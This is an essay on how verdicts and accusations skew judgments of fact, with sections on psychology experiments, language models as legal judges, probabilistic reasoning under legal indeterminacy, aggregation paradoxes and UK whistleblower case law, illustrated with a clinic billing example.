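What someone intended is a factual question, but people's answers depend partly on whether they think the result was bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman approves a new programme because it will make money. He knows that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all about that. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he helped the environment intentionally.

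In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and cares only about taking the hill. When the order sent the soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of enemy fire, 30% said he did that intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated the blame deserved for bad side effects at 4.8 out of 6 on average, and the praise deserved for good ones at 1.4. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the effect intentional.

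The samples were small, but the result has held up well. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and among people of different ages.

The main dispute is about how to interpret the answers. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued that people use "intentionally" to convey blame. In their view, saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse for him, so people avoid saying it, whatever they believe about his state of mind. In reply, Knobe notes that they accept his claim about how people ordinarily talk. He thinks moral considerations play an important role in how people use the word.

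Edouard Machery proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. People may see the harm as a loss the chairman accepts to get the profit, and they generally think that people incur such losses intentionally. For example, a customer who learns that the drink he wants now costs a dollar more pays the extra dollar intentionally, even though he would rather keep it.

Someone checking an accusation can avoid most of this dispute. In both versions of the story, the chairman foresaw the side effect, did not aim at it and did not care about it. The disagreement was about whether to call that "intentional". "The manager overbilled intentionally" is therefore a poor factual claim, even apart from the judgment in "overbilled". The assistant could estimate separately how likely it is that she expected the insurer to pay for note-writing, that this was her aim, and that she thought the tariff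 allowed it. A court could then apply its own definition of intent.

### One video, different dangers

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a claim by Victor Harris, who was paralysed when a police officer rammed his car to end a high-speed chase. Eight justices thought a video from the police cars showed the danger of his driving so plainly that no reasonable jury could accept his version of events. Justice Stevens watched the same video and thought it supported Harris. The Court put the video online for anyone to check.

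In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. Viewers then rated their agreement with several statements on a six-point scale. About three quarters agreed that the danger justified ramming the car, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police for the risk to the public.

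However, Black viewers, Democrats and people with egalitarian values saw less danger in Harris's driving and were less willing to justify the ramming than the groups they are compared with here. The figures are the differences between the groups' average ratings.

| Statement | Black and white viewers | Democrats and Republicans | Egalitarian and hierarchical viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
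| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| The danger justified ending the chase as the officer did | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

In every column, the gap is smallest for the risk to the public and largest for whether the ramming was justified, the most openly evaluative of the three. When Kahan and colleagues controlled for viewers' other characteristics, holding egalitarian or hierarchical values still had a significant effect on whether viewers thought the ramming was justified, but no longer on the risk they perceived to the public. All the characteristics together accounted for only about 4% to 14% of the variation in answers, depending on the statement.

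Kahan and colleagues attribute the differences to a tendency to resolve disputed facts in ways that support one's group and its values. That may well be right, but their study compares existing groups, so it cannot rule out simpler causes. For example, people with different experiences of the police might sincerely disagree about what Harris would have done if the officers had let him go. The viewers also hadn't heard lawyers' arguments or discussed the case with each other, as a jury would.

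"Great risk of death" is partly a judgment, unlike the number of oncoming cars Harris passed on the wrong side of the road.

### Evidence that shifts to fit a verdict

To see whether a verdict changes someone's view of the evidence, researchers need to question the same person before and after. Holyoak and Simon (1999) did this with 54 students in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. The students first answered questions about separate situations, such as whether an investor had posted a message out of spite. They then read a libel case that raised the same questions.

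In the case, Quest, a software company, blamed its collapse on a negative message that a shareholder, Smith, posted online. Three of the disputes were factual: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and what Smith's motive was. The other three concerned rules or policy. In one, Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which libel law covers, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which was exempt according to the case materials.

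The main analysis left out six students who changed sides partway through. The other 48 split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet 75% chose one of the top two levels of confidence in their verdict. Holyoak and Simon scored the students' views from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest). Before reading the case, those who would later side with Quest averaged 0.37 and those who would later side with Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and views on all six disputes had moved towards the verdict.

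The students' factual and legal views also became positively correlated. Before they read the case, the belief that a message like Smith's would cause a collapse had a correlation of −0.30 with the belief that the internet resembles a newspaper. Afterwards the correlation was 0.53. The cause of a bankruptcy has no bearing on what the internet resembles, so the two opinions seem to have become linked because both supported the same verdict. If the billing assistant works this way, its errors about the minutes and about the tariff will tend to occur together, and multiplying its two probabilities as if they were independent could give the wrong result.

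Some of the students had to wait for another judge's ruling before giving a verdict, and rated the arguments in the meantime. Their views had already shifted by then and did not shift significantly further after the verdict, so the students were not just defending a decision they had already made.

These results could still partly reflect people who noticed different things in the case and voted accordingly. Holyoak and Simon provided better evidence with an experiment in which they made one of the twelve arguments more or less favourable to one side. According to *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001), this change produced more verdicts for the side it favoured and also shifted opinions on all the other arguments, including some unrelated to the altered one.

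*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports a similar pattern for factual evidence in another legal case. When participants changed their preferred decision, their evaluations of the facts changed to match. The effect does not require an accusation, since Simon and others reported in a conference paper that it occurred both when people judged a defendant's guilt and when they judged whether a dating couple would get married.

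It can be reasonable for one opinion to change with another. If Smith's message was well founded, that is some reason to think he wanted to warn other investors. Simon and Read's *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* describes this kind of reasoning as a way to draw sensible conclusions from many conflicting cues. It becomes a mistake when people treat the verdict as evidence. For example, deciding that the tariff excludes notes should not make the assistant more confident that the clinician left at 10:45, because the tariff's meaning is not evidence of when the clinician left.

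### Language models as judges and jurors

Language models may be less prone to some of these influences. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

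The human judges responded to sympathy. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran call it "a formalist judge". According to Tech.co's *Study*, a press report, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the human judges, but none worked.

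Posner and Saran (2025) don't regard this as a reason to replace judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the research, they recommend using AI to support human judgment. But for an assistant whose task is to apply a tariff to agreed facts, indifference to a sympathetic manager is a good sign.

The experiment provides limited evidence because it used a single case and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Its 31 judges were also spread over four versions, with only about eight judges per version. More importantly, the experiment measured how the appeal came out, so it doesn't rule out that a model could ignore sympathy when it applies the law but still let a dislike of the defendant affect its account of what he did.

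In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) asked twenty models to act as jurors in controversial criminal cases where the defendant could plausibly claim a justification. The base case stayed the same while the defendant's background and courtroom statement varied, and the models made 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements could lead to harsher verdicts, and Wu suggests that the simulated jurors may take emotion as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. If so, the tone of a statement changed what the models inferred about the events. The jurors' assigned political ideologies also strongly affected severity, but this partly reflects how well the models followed instructions.

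In NYU Shanghai's study *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for conviction, but they showed similar psychological biases. A model with a higher threshold can therefore still interpret the evidence in a skewed way.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models showed an elevated effect but did somewhat better than people on some other biases. Results varied between models and between runs. The effect could easily distort judgments of fact. If the clinic and the insurer give different accounts of a phone call about the tariff, an assistant that already sees the insurer as the victim might believe the insurer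 for that reason alone.

These experiments mainly concern verdicts, severity and opinions of the people involved. To find out whether the word "fraud" changes a model's estimate of the minutes, one would have to ask for that estimate both with and without the word.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

One precaution is to use a separate fact-finder who doesn't know the charge. An experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) supports this precaution in forensic science. Five fingerprint examiners looked at pairs of prints that each of them had declared a match years earlier, but this time the researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The sample is tiny, but the prints were the same both times, so the story about them is the most likely cause.

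Telling a fact-finder not to reach a verdict is probably not enough. Simon and colleagues told some students to put off their decision, others only to memorise the libel case, and others only to understand it. In all three experiments, the students' views of the arguments still shifted towards a coherent position. In the earlier study, the students' opinions stayed mostly separate because they answered the first set of questions before they knew there was a case. A fact-finder should therefore see only the material needed for its own question.

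This is easier to arrange with software than with people. In one call, a language model could estimate when the clinician left the room from the time stamps, without seeing the tariff or the complaint. In a separate call, it could estimate what the manager believed from her emails. Someone who knows the alleged wrong still has to choose the questions, and the model may infer their purpose. Including questions about appointments that nobody suspects would make that purpose harder to infer.

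Blinding can make verdicts harsher. In the labelling experiment, people who did not know the rule reported more of the banned features, so turning their answers directly into verdicts would have given harsher results than asking people whether the rule was broken. A blind fact-finder should therefore give a measurement or a probability instead of a yes or no. Whoever applies the rule can then decide and state how much benefit of the doubt to give.

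Another precaution is to write down the description of the facts before anyone classifies them, because memory is a poor substitute for a record. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they read the case. Those who had sided with Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their real average was −0.30. Those who had sided with Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With only 18 students, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, but a written record avoids the problem anyway.

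Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask about the facts first. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. When Balagopalan and colleagues checked for an effect of order in their own task, they found none, probably because a photograph and a short rule leave much less to reinterpret than a criminal trial does.

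People can also add to a fixed description. Everyone who watched the police chase had the same list of agreed facts but they still disagreed about the danger. If a classification depends on something the description leaves out, the question should go back to the fact-finder. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that understanding how verdicts skew evidence makes it possible to design procedures that reduce errors at trial. This is plausible, but each procedure still needs to be tested separately.

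A tester can check whether the charge affects an assistant's judgment of the facts by changing the charge while keeping the evidence the same. For example, the tester could give the assistant each of 100 billing files twice, in separate sessions, once with the cover note "fraud investigation" and once with the cover note "staffing review". Each time, the assistant would estimate the probability that the clinician spent less than 50 minutes with the patient. If the estimates average 70% with the first note and 62% with the second, changing the note has moved the average by 8 percentage points.

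That shift may be rational. Investigators usually have some reason to suspect fraud, so the note could be weak evidence about the minutes. The tester can remove this reason for the shift by telling the assistant that a computer assigned the notes at random. Any shift that remains is contamination, or a sign that the assistant did not believe the tester. Irrelevant text alone can change some models' answers, so the tester could add a third note on an unrelated subject to measure how much it moves the estimates.

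An audit of the same 100 files would show which estimates were more accurate. If the clinician spent less than 50 minutes with the patient in 61 of them, the word "fraud" made the assistant's estimates too high by 9 points on average. If the number was 71, the staffing note made its estimates too low by about the same amount.

The tester can also keep the cover note the same and vary the law. Half of the sessions would include a tariff that expressly counts time spent writing notes, and the other half a tariff that expressly excludes it. The assistant's answer about whether the claim was false should change with the tariff, at least where the clinician wrote notes for the rest of the hour. Its estimate of the minutes should stay the same.

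## Combining the two uncertainties

An assistant that has judged the minutes and the tariff separately still has to say how likely it is that the clinic broke the law. It can work this out by listing what might have happened and multiplying the probability of each possibility by the probability that it counts as wrongdoing:

P(unlawful) = Σ P(Dᵢ) × P(unlawful | Dᵢ)

Each Dᵢ is one possible description of the facts, and the vertical bar means "given that". To keep the clinic example short, suppose the manager's knowledge is established. She knew what happened in the appointments and believed that notes did not count, and nobody disputes that 15 minutes would be material. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

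| What happened | Probability | Probability that it was unlawful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician was with the patient for 60 minutes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 minutes with the patient, then 15 minutes of notes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 45 minutes with the patient and no notes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.5 |

The descriptions must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Each must also be detailed enough that only the legal question remains uncertain. If the middle row included clinicians who wrote for five minutes and then made coffee, the 0.4 would partly reflect doubt about the facts. If the manager's beliefs were also uncertain, each row would have to be split according to what she believed.

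Multiplying one overall probability for the facts by one for the law gives a figure that is much too low, because in the bottom row the billing is unlawful on either reading of the tariff. The appointments were 80% likely to have ended early and the tariff is 40% likely to exclude notes, so multiplying gives 32%.

The same sum works for "morally wrong" if moral judgments can have probabilities, which expressivists have had trouble showing.

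### What the total hides

Two other clinics could also get a total of 0.5. At one, time stamps prove that clinicians spent the last 15 minutes on notes, but the tariff is equally likely to include or exclude that time. At the other, the tariff expressly excludes notes, but it is equally likely that patients got 60 minutes or 45. The first case needs a lawyer to interpret the tariff, not more time stamps, while the second needs only an inspection to establish how much time patients got.

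In the original clinic case, both the facts and their classification are uncertain, and an inspection would help more than a ruling. An inspection that established the facts would change the probability from 0.5 to 0, 0.4 or 1. A ruling on the tariff would change it to 0.8 if notes don't count and 0.3 if they do. When a claim has probability p and the assistant reports p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. The expected score would fall to 0.12 after an inspection, because only the middle row of the table would leave any doubt, and to 0.19 after a ruling.

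The inspection therefore removes about half of the expected error, and the ruling removes about a quarter. If they cost the same, the insurer should send the inspector first. But a ruling would apply to every clinic that bills under this tariff, so an insurer with hundreds of similar cases might sensibly seek the ruling first.

### When the tariff has no answer

If the tariff is indeterminate on notes, the 0.4 in the middle row can be a forecast of a ruling, but not the probability that the billing was already unlawful. The simplest remedy is to calculate the total both ways, which gives 0.3 if the middle row counts as lawful and 0.8 if it counts as unlawful. The assistant can replace its single figure with that range.

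People also give ranges when they have too little evidence to choose a number, and then they expect any further relevant evidence to narrow the range. Here, an inspection would narrow the range to the single value 1 if it found that nobody wrote notes, but would widen it to 0 to 1 if it found that everybody did, and further reading could not then narrow it.

The assistant may also be unsure whether the tariff is indeterminate. It might think there is a 50% chance that the tariff has an answer and, if it does, a 40% chance that the answer excludes notes. The 0.5 in the middle row then divides into 0.1 for unlawful, 0.15 for lawful and 0.25 for indeterminate, and the range becomes 0.4 to 0.65. Someone who agrees with Dworkin that legal questions almost always have answers would get a result very close to the original 0.5.

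### What to believe about an open question

The assistant can calculate a range, but philosophers disagree about how confident anyone should be in a claim that may be indeterminate. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, proposes that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the probability that the claim is determinately true. For the clinic, the assistant's degree of belief would then be 0.3 in "unlawful" and 0.2 in "lawful". These add up to 0.5, whereas ordinary probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1. The remaining 0.5 is the probability that the question is indeterminate.

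Field keeps ordinary logic, so the assistant should still be certain that the billing was either unlawful or not. He also mentions that one could write the attitude as an interval, from the degree of belief in the claim to 1 minus the degree of belief in its denial, which again gives 0.3 to 0.8.

He gives up the usual sum because speculating about a question with no determinate answer seems misguided. He compares two mathematicians who consider the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the size of the set of real numbers that the standard axioms don't settle. One has degrees of belief in the hypothesis and its denial that add up to 1, so she may wonder which is true and look for evidence. The other's add up to less than 1, and she thinks that talk of evidence is a mistake and that both options are worth developing. Similarly, an assistant that assigns 0.4 to "the tariff excludes notes" has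 a reason to keep searching old rulings, but an assistant that is sure the tariff is indeterminate doesn't.

If everyone wrote notes and the tariff is certainly indeterminate, then after the inspection Field's assistant has a degree of belief of zero in both "unlawful" and "not unlawful", while being certain that one of them holds. This is awkward because zero usually means that someone has ruled a claim out.

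*Indeterminacy and Triviality* shows that the zeros are hard to avoid. It starts from the plausible principle that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true. The paper supports this principle with an argument about betting. Someone certain that Frida is tall should be willing to bet heavily on it, but such a bet seems rash if they doubt that she is determinately tall. Together with a few modest assumptions, the principle implies that we should give zero credence to a claim we know to be indeterminate.

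To see why, suppose the assistant gives some credence to "the billing was unlawful, but not determinately so". If it then learned exactly that, it would become certain both that the billing was unlawful and that it was not determinately unlawful, which the principle forbids. So it must give the combination no credence from the start. Field can accept this result, since his theory already implies it. Anyone who finds it absurd has to reject the principle or one of the other assumptions.

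Schiffer (2003) avoids the zeros by distinguishing two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief, such as a belief about how a coin landed, obeys the rules of probability, while vagueness-related partial belief does not. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, a review of Schiffer's book, describes the vagueness-related kind as ambivalence. Someone who looks at a man with thinning hair feels pulled towards both "bald" and "not bald", without thinking there is a hidden fact to discover. According to Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, the approach starts from the observation that vagueness characteristically comes with a kind of partial belief.

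The two kinds can coexist, as in MacFarlane's example of a man whose number of hairs is unknown. The same method gives the assistant standard beliefs of 0.3 in "unlawful" and 0.2 in "lawful", as Field's view does. If knowing that the clinicians wrote notes would leave it drawn 40% towards "unlawful" and 60% towards "lawful", it also has vagueness-related beliefs of 0.2 and 0.3. The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires.

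The distinction matters most when several elements are borderline. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the claim was false and whether 15 minutes was material, and the assistant half-believes each. If these were ordinary independent uncertainties, its confidence that both elements hold would be 0.25, and further borderline elements would lower it towards zero. Schiffer uses the lower of the two numbers, so it stays at 0.5. MacFarlane finds this natural in a similar case, where one coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old.

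But MacFarlane also shows that the rules give wrong results in other cases. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline tall. Someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. Under Schiffer's rules, she should believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, exactly as much as "both are tall", even though Tek is taller. In another of MacFarlane's examples, four numbers that should add up to 1 add up to 0.97. He still thinks the distinction is promising but says it needs a proper set of rules. Field finds it unsatisfactory to have two kinds of belief that obey different laws when neither is a special case of the other.

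### Acting on one reading

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Robert Williams (2014) uses a separate probability for each way of settling the indeterminacy. On one reading of the tariff, the clinic's billing has a 0.3 probability of being unlawful, and on the other it has a 0.8 probability. This approach keeps only those two figures, not the range between them, because neither reading gives a figure such as 0.5. Williams thinks it would be "utterly ad hoc" to include the values in between.

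The gap affects what one should do. In Williams's main example, a selfish man named Alpha is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest money now that will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party. If Alpha simply had a 50% chance of surviving, he could weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and on Williams's figures investing would be clearly better. But if his survival is indeterminate, Williams's theory permits either choice, because investing would be best if Omega were Alpha and the party would be best if he were not.

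He calls the rule that permits both choices Caprice. Under another rule, Randomize, Alpha picks between them at random, with chances that match the share of readings that favour each. Neither rule permits a compromise that is second best on every reading. Suppose that, at the clinic, a report to the insurer is worth 10 if the billing was unlawful and −10 if it was lawful. A cautious note to the clinic's lawyer is worth 6 if the billing was unlawful and −4 if it was lawful, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way.

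| Action | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.5 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the insurer | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Cautious note to the lawyer | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant with an ordinary probability of 0.5 should write the note. Under Williams's rules, it may report the clinic or do nothing, but it may not write the note, because the note isn't the best choice at either 0.3 or 0.8. This result is unattractive, since most people would recommend asking a cautious question when a tariff is unclear. It is less troubling if asking could lead the insurer to clarify the tariff, because that benefit might make the note the best choice on both readings.

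Williams also wants a person's choices to fit together over time. Once Alpha has invested, he should not later sell the investment back at a loss by reasoning that he won't be Omega. Likewise, an assistant that has treated notes as excluded for one clinic should keep to that reading. But if someone wiped Alpha's memory and offered him the choice again, he might well choose differently.

Separate sessions of a language model are in much the same position as Alpha without his memory. On Williams's view, if two sessions read an indeterminate tariff differently, that alone doesn't show that either reasoned badly. Two clinics that bill the same way could still reasonably complain about being treated differently. The remedy is to record the first reading and give it to later sessions.

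*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to the theory and proposes alternatives while defending the view that no requirement of rationality essentially connects different times. Williams himself surveys approaches to moral cases in *Indeterminate Oughts* and says it is too early to know which will be vindicated.

For the clinic, the accounts compare as follows.

| Account | "Unlawful" | "Lawful" |
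|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Schiffer | 0.3 standard, 0.2 vagueness-related | 0.2 standard, 0.3 vagueness-related |
| Williams | 0.3 on one reading, 0.8 on the other | 0.7 on one reading, 0.2 on the other |

Field's and Williams's figures can both be calculated from the same three probabilities: 0.3 that the conduct is clearly unlawful, 0.2 that it is clearly lawful and 0.5 that the question is open. The figures from ordinary probability and Schiffer's account also depend on the 40% lean towards "unlawful". An assistant that records these numbers separately doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute for its readers.

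### Calibrated parts, miscalibrated whole

Where the law does have answers, a tester can check the assistant's facts and classifications separately, as described earlier. But good calibration on both doesn't guarantee good calibration on the combined judgment.

Suppose a system checks equal numbers of home visits and clinic appointments, billed under many different tariffs. Each case raises a factual question, whether the allegation is true, and a legal question, whether the conduct would be unlawful if it were. If the allegation is false, nothing unlawful happened. Within each type of case, the answers to the two questions are unrelated.

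| | Home visits | Clinic appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: stated probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Facts: true rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Classification: stated probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Classification: true rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrongdoing: forecast | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wrongdoing: true rate | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The system always assigns the alleged facts a probability of 0.5, and half of the allegations across all the cases are true, so it is perfectly calibrated on the facts. It is also perfectly calibrated on the classification. Yet it forecasts 400 cases of wrongdoing among 1,000 home visits, where there are 640, and 100 among 1,000 appointments, where there are 40. The expected calibration error of its combined forecasts of wrongdoing is 15 percentage points.

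The system goes wrong because it ignores the type of case when it judges the facts. Its estimate of 0.5 is right on average, but too low for home visits and too high for appointments. Those errors are correlated with its classification figures, so they don't cancel when it multiplies the two.

The combined forecast can also be right when both of its parts are wrong. Suppose a system always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the facts and 0.6 to the classification, while the true rates are 0.6 and 0.8. Its forecast of wrongdoing is 0.48, which is exactly right, although each part is off by 20 points. The errors would show up if, for example, the insurer rewrote its tariffs so that the alleged conduct was always unlawful. The system would then forecast 0.8, but the true rate would be 0.6. Until then, the insurer would probably spend too much on lawyers and too little on inspections.

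A system is calibrated on the total if wrongdoing occurs in 48% of the cases where it forecasts 48%, and likewise for every other forecast. To achieve this without errors that happen to cancel out, it needs both probabilities to match the outcomes. Among all the cases where it gave the facts probability p and the classification probability q, the allegation should be true in a share p, and the conduct should be unlawful in a share q of those with a true allegation. Wrongdoing then occurs in a share p × q of all these cases.

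The home visits fail the first half of this condition, because the allegation is true in 80% of the cases where the system gives 0.5 and 0.8. The second half covers only cases with true allegations, because facts and law can be related even among cases with the same figures. For example, suppose a system always gives 0.5 and 0.5, and half of its cases have a true allegation and an unfavourable tariff while the other half have neither. Each figure is calibrated on its own, but the true rate of wrongdoing is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.25.

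Checking the joint condition takes a lot of data. Ten bins for the facts and ten for the classification make 100 combinations, so having 100 cases in each would require 10,000 cases with both an audit and a legal answer. A tester with a few hundred such cases could use two or three broad bins for each part, which would still have caught the problem with the home visits. When a case has several possible descriptions, as the clinic's does, the condition applies to the whole set of stated probabilities, and checking it takes even more data.

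### A majority for each part but not for the verdict

A similar problem arises when several people or model sessions judge the same accusation. If the manager's knowledge is again established, three judges might assess one of the clinic's claims as follows.

| | Did the clinician leave at 10:45 and write notes? | Would a claim on those facts be unlawful? | Was this claim unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
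| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No, she stayed until 11:00 | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. Two judges accept the facts, and two think such facts would make a claim unlawful, yet two find that this claim was lawful.

Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) analysed it in appeal courts, using a contract dispute in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. A court can count the judges' votes on the outcome or on each issue, and the two methods can produce opposite results. Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better, and recommend that the judges discuss the problem openly and hold a "metavote" on which to use, based on factors such as how serious the consequences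 are and whether the issues are independent. In *The Many as One* (2004), they point out that the same pattern of opinions also causes problems in political decisions.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each condition. The same could happen with an accusation of fraud, which has several elements. If one auditor doubted falsity, another knowledge and a third materiality, all three would clear the manager, but counting their votes on each element separately would lead to a finding of fraud.

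List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can remove the problem entirely, because none can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all voters alike, treat all questions alike and always produce consistent group judgments. A group has to give up at least one of these conditions, usually by overruling the majority on at least one question. It could let the votes on the parts determine the verdict, or keep the majority's verdict and overrule the majority on one of the parts.

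However, List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that a panel avoids the paradox if its judges can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Judges who differ only in how suspicious they are of clinics could probably be lined up this way. The three judges in the table can't be, because one doubts the facts and another doubts the law.

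Where the paradox can arise, voting on the parts leads to more findings of wrongdoing than voting on the verdict. Suppose each of three judges has a 70% chance of being right on each question, and their errors are independent. If the clinic did break the law, the judges find against it 61% of the time when they vote on the parts and 49% of the time when they vote on the verdict. If the alleged facts are true but lawful, they wrongly find against it 17% of the time when they vote on the parts and 11% when they vote on the verdict. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether a false accusation is worse than a failure to detect wrongdoing.

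The paradox also means that if a tester uses the majority's answers as reference answers for all three questions in the table, an assistant can get full marks only by contradicting itself. If it answers yes on the facts and the classification, and therefore yes on the verdict, its verdict is marked wrong. The tester should choose a counting method in advance and derive all the reference answers from it. Keeping each judge's answers together, rather than recording only separate vote shares, also preserves the reason for the verdict.

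Developers need the same care when they run a model many times and take the most common answer. If 99 sessions divide equally among the three judges' patterns, 66 accept the facts, 66 think the facts, if true, would make the claim unlawful, and 66 conclude that the claim was lawful. A program that assembled a report from the three most common answers would produce a contradictory report, even though every session was consistent.

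List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments, but averaging probabilities can cause a similar conflict. Suppose half of the sessions give the facts a probability of 0.9 and the classification 0.1, while the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives a 0.09 probability of wrongdoing in every session. If the developer first averages each part across sessions, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. That would be the better figure if the sessions' answers were random noise around correct estimates of 0.5. But a split this sharp suggests that the answers come from two different interpretations of the case, so the developer should look at the reasons given in each session before averaging.

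The evidence from 99 sessions is also weaker than the evidence from 99 judges with independent errors. If the model has learned an outdated version of the tariff, most of the sessions may contain the same mistake, and either way of counting will then support the wrong answer.

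## What a report should say about each uncertainty

The billing assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the appointments ended early and a 40% chance that the tariff excludes notes. It could use the word "fraud" in an email, or it could send a list of times and let the reader work out why they matter. Employees who report wrongdoing are also sometimes wrong about what happened and sometimes wrong about the law, and legislators and courts have had to decide which of these mistakes to forgive.

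### Honest mistakes about the law

In 2004 Michael Babula, an American, began teaching business studies at a London college. His students told him that the previous lecturer had separated the Islamic students from the others, taught them religion in class, and said he wished an attack like that of 11 September 2001 would happen in London. Babula told the college, asked the CIA and FBI for advice, and then went to the London police. He later resigned and claimed the college had mistreated him for speaking up.

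British law protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a few other kinds of wrongdoing. Babula said he had believed that the lecturer was inciting racial hatred. The employment tribunal took his account of the facts as given because it considered this point before hearing any evidence. It concluded that the lecturer had at worst incited religious hatred, which was not an offence at the time. Babula's mistake was therefore only about legal classification.

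Babula lost because of *Kraus v Penna* (2003), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker's reasonable belief could concern the facts but not the existence of a legal duty. A worker could therefore keep his protection after a reasonable mistake about the facts, but not after a reasonable mistake about the law. The chairman of the tribunal that heard Babula's case applied the rule with great reluctance, according to *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2006), the Court of Appeal decision that let Babula appeal. The chairman mentioned critics who thought the law should not demand "legal clairvoyance" from ordinary workers.

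The Court of Appeal rejected the reasoning in *Kraus* in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Lord Justice Wall held that a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, or if the facts are true but do not amount to an offence. He thought it unrealistic to expect people in factories, shops and offices to know the criminal law in detail. The court sent the case back to the tribunal, as Thompsons Solicitors' *Babula v Waltham Forest College* reports.

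Wall also said that a tribunal had to decide whether the worker believed that the information met one of the statutory descriptions, whether that belief was reasonable, and whether the worker spoke in good faith. The Employment Appeal Tribunal quotes this list in *Chesterton Global Ltd v Nurmohamed* (2015). In 2013 Parliament dropped the good-faith condition and added a requirement that the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest.

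Tribunals still sometimes make the mistake of asking whether the worker was right. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant had told her employer that the man reviewing her work was disqualified from being a company director but still appeared as one. The original tribunal rejected her claim partly because nobody had proved an offence. Lord Fairley held that it should have decided what she believed and whether someone in her position could reasonably believe it. He sent that part of her case to a new tribunal but upheld the finding that the firm had dismissed her for other reasons.

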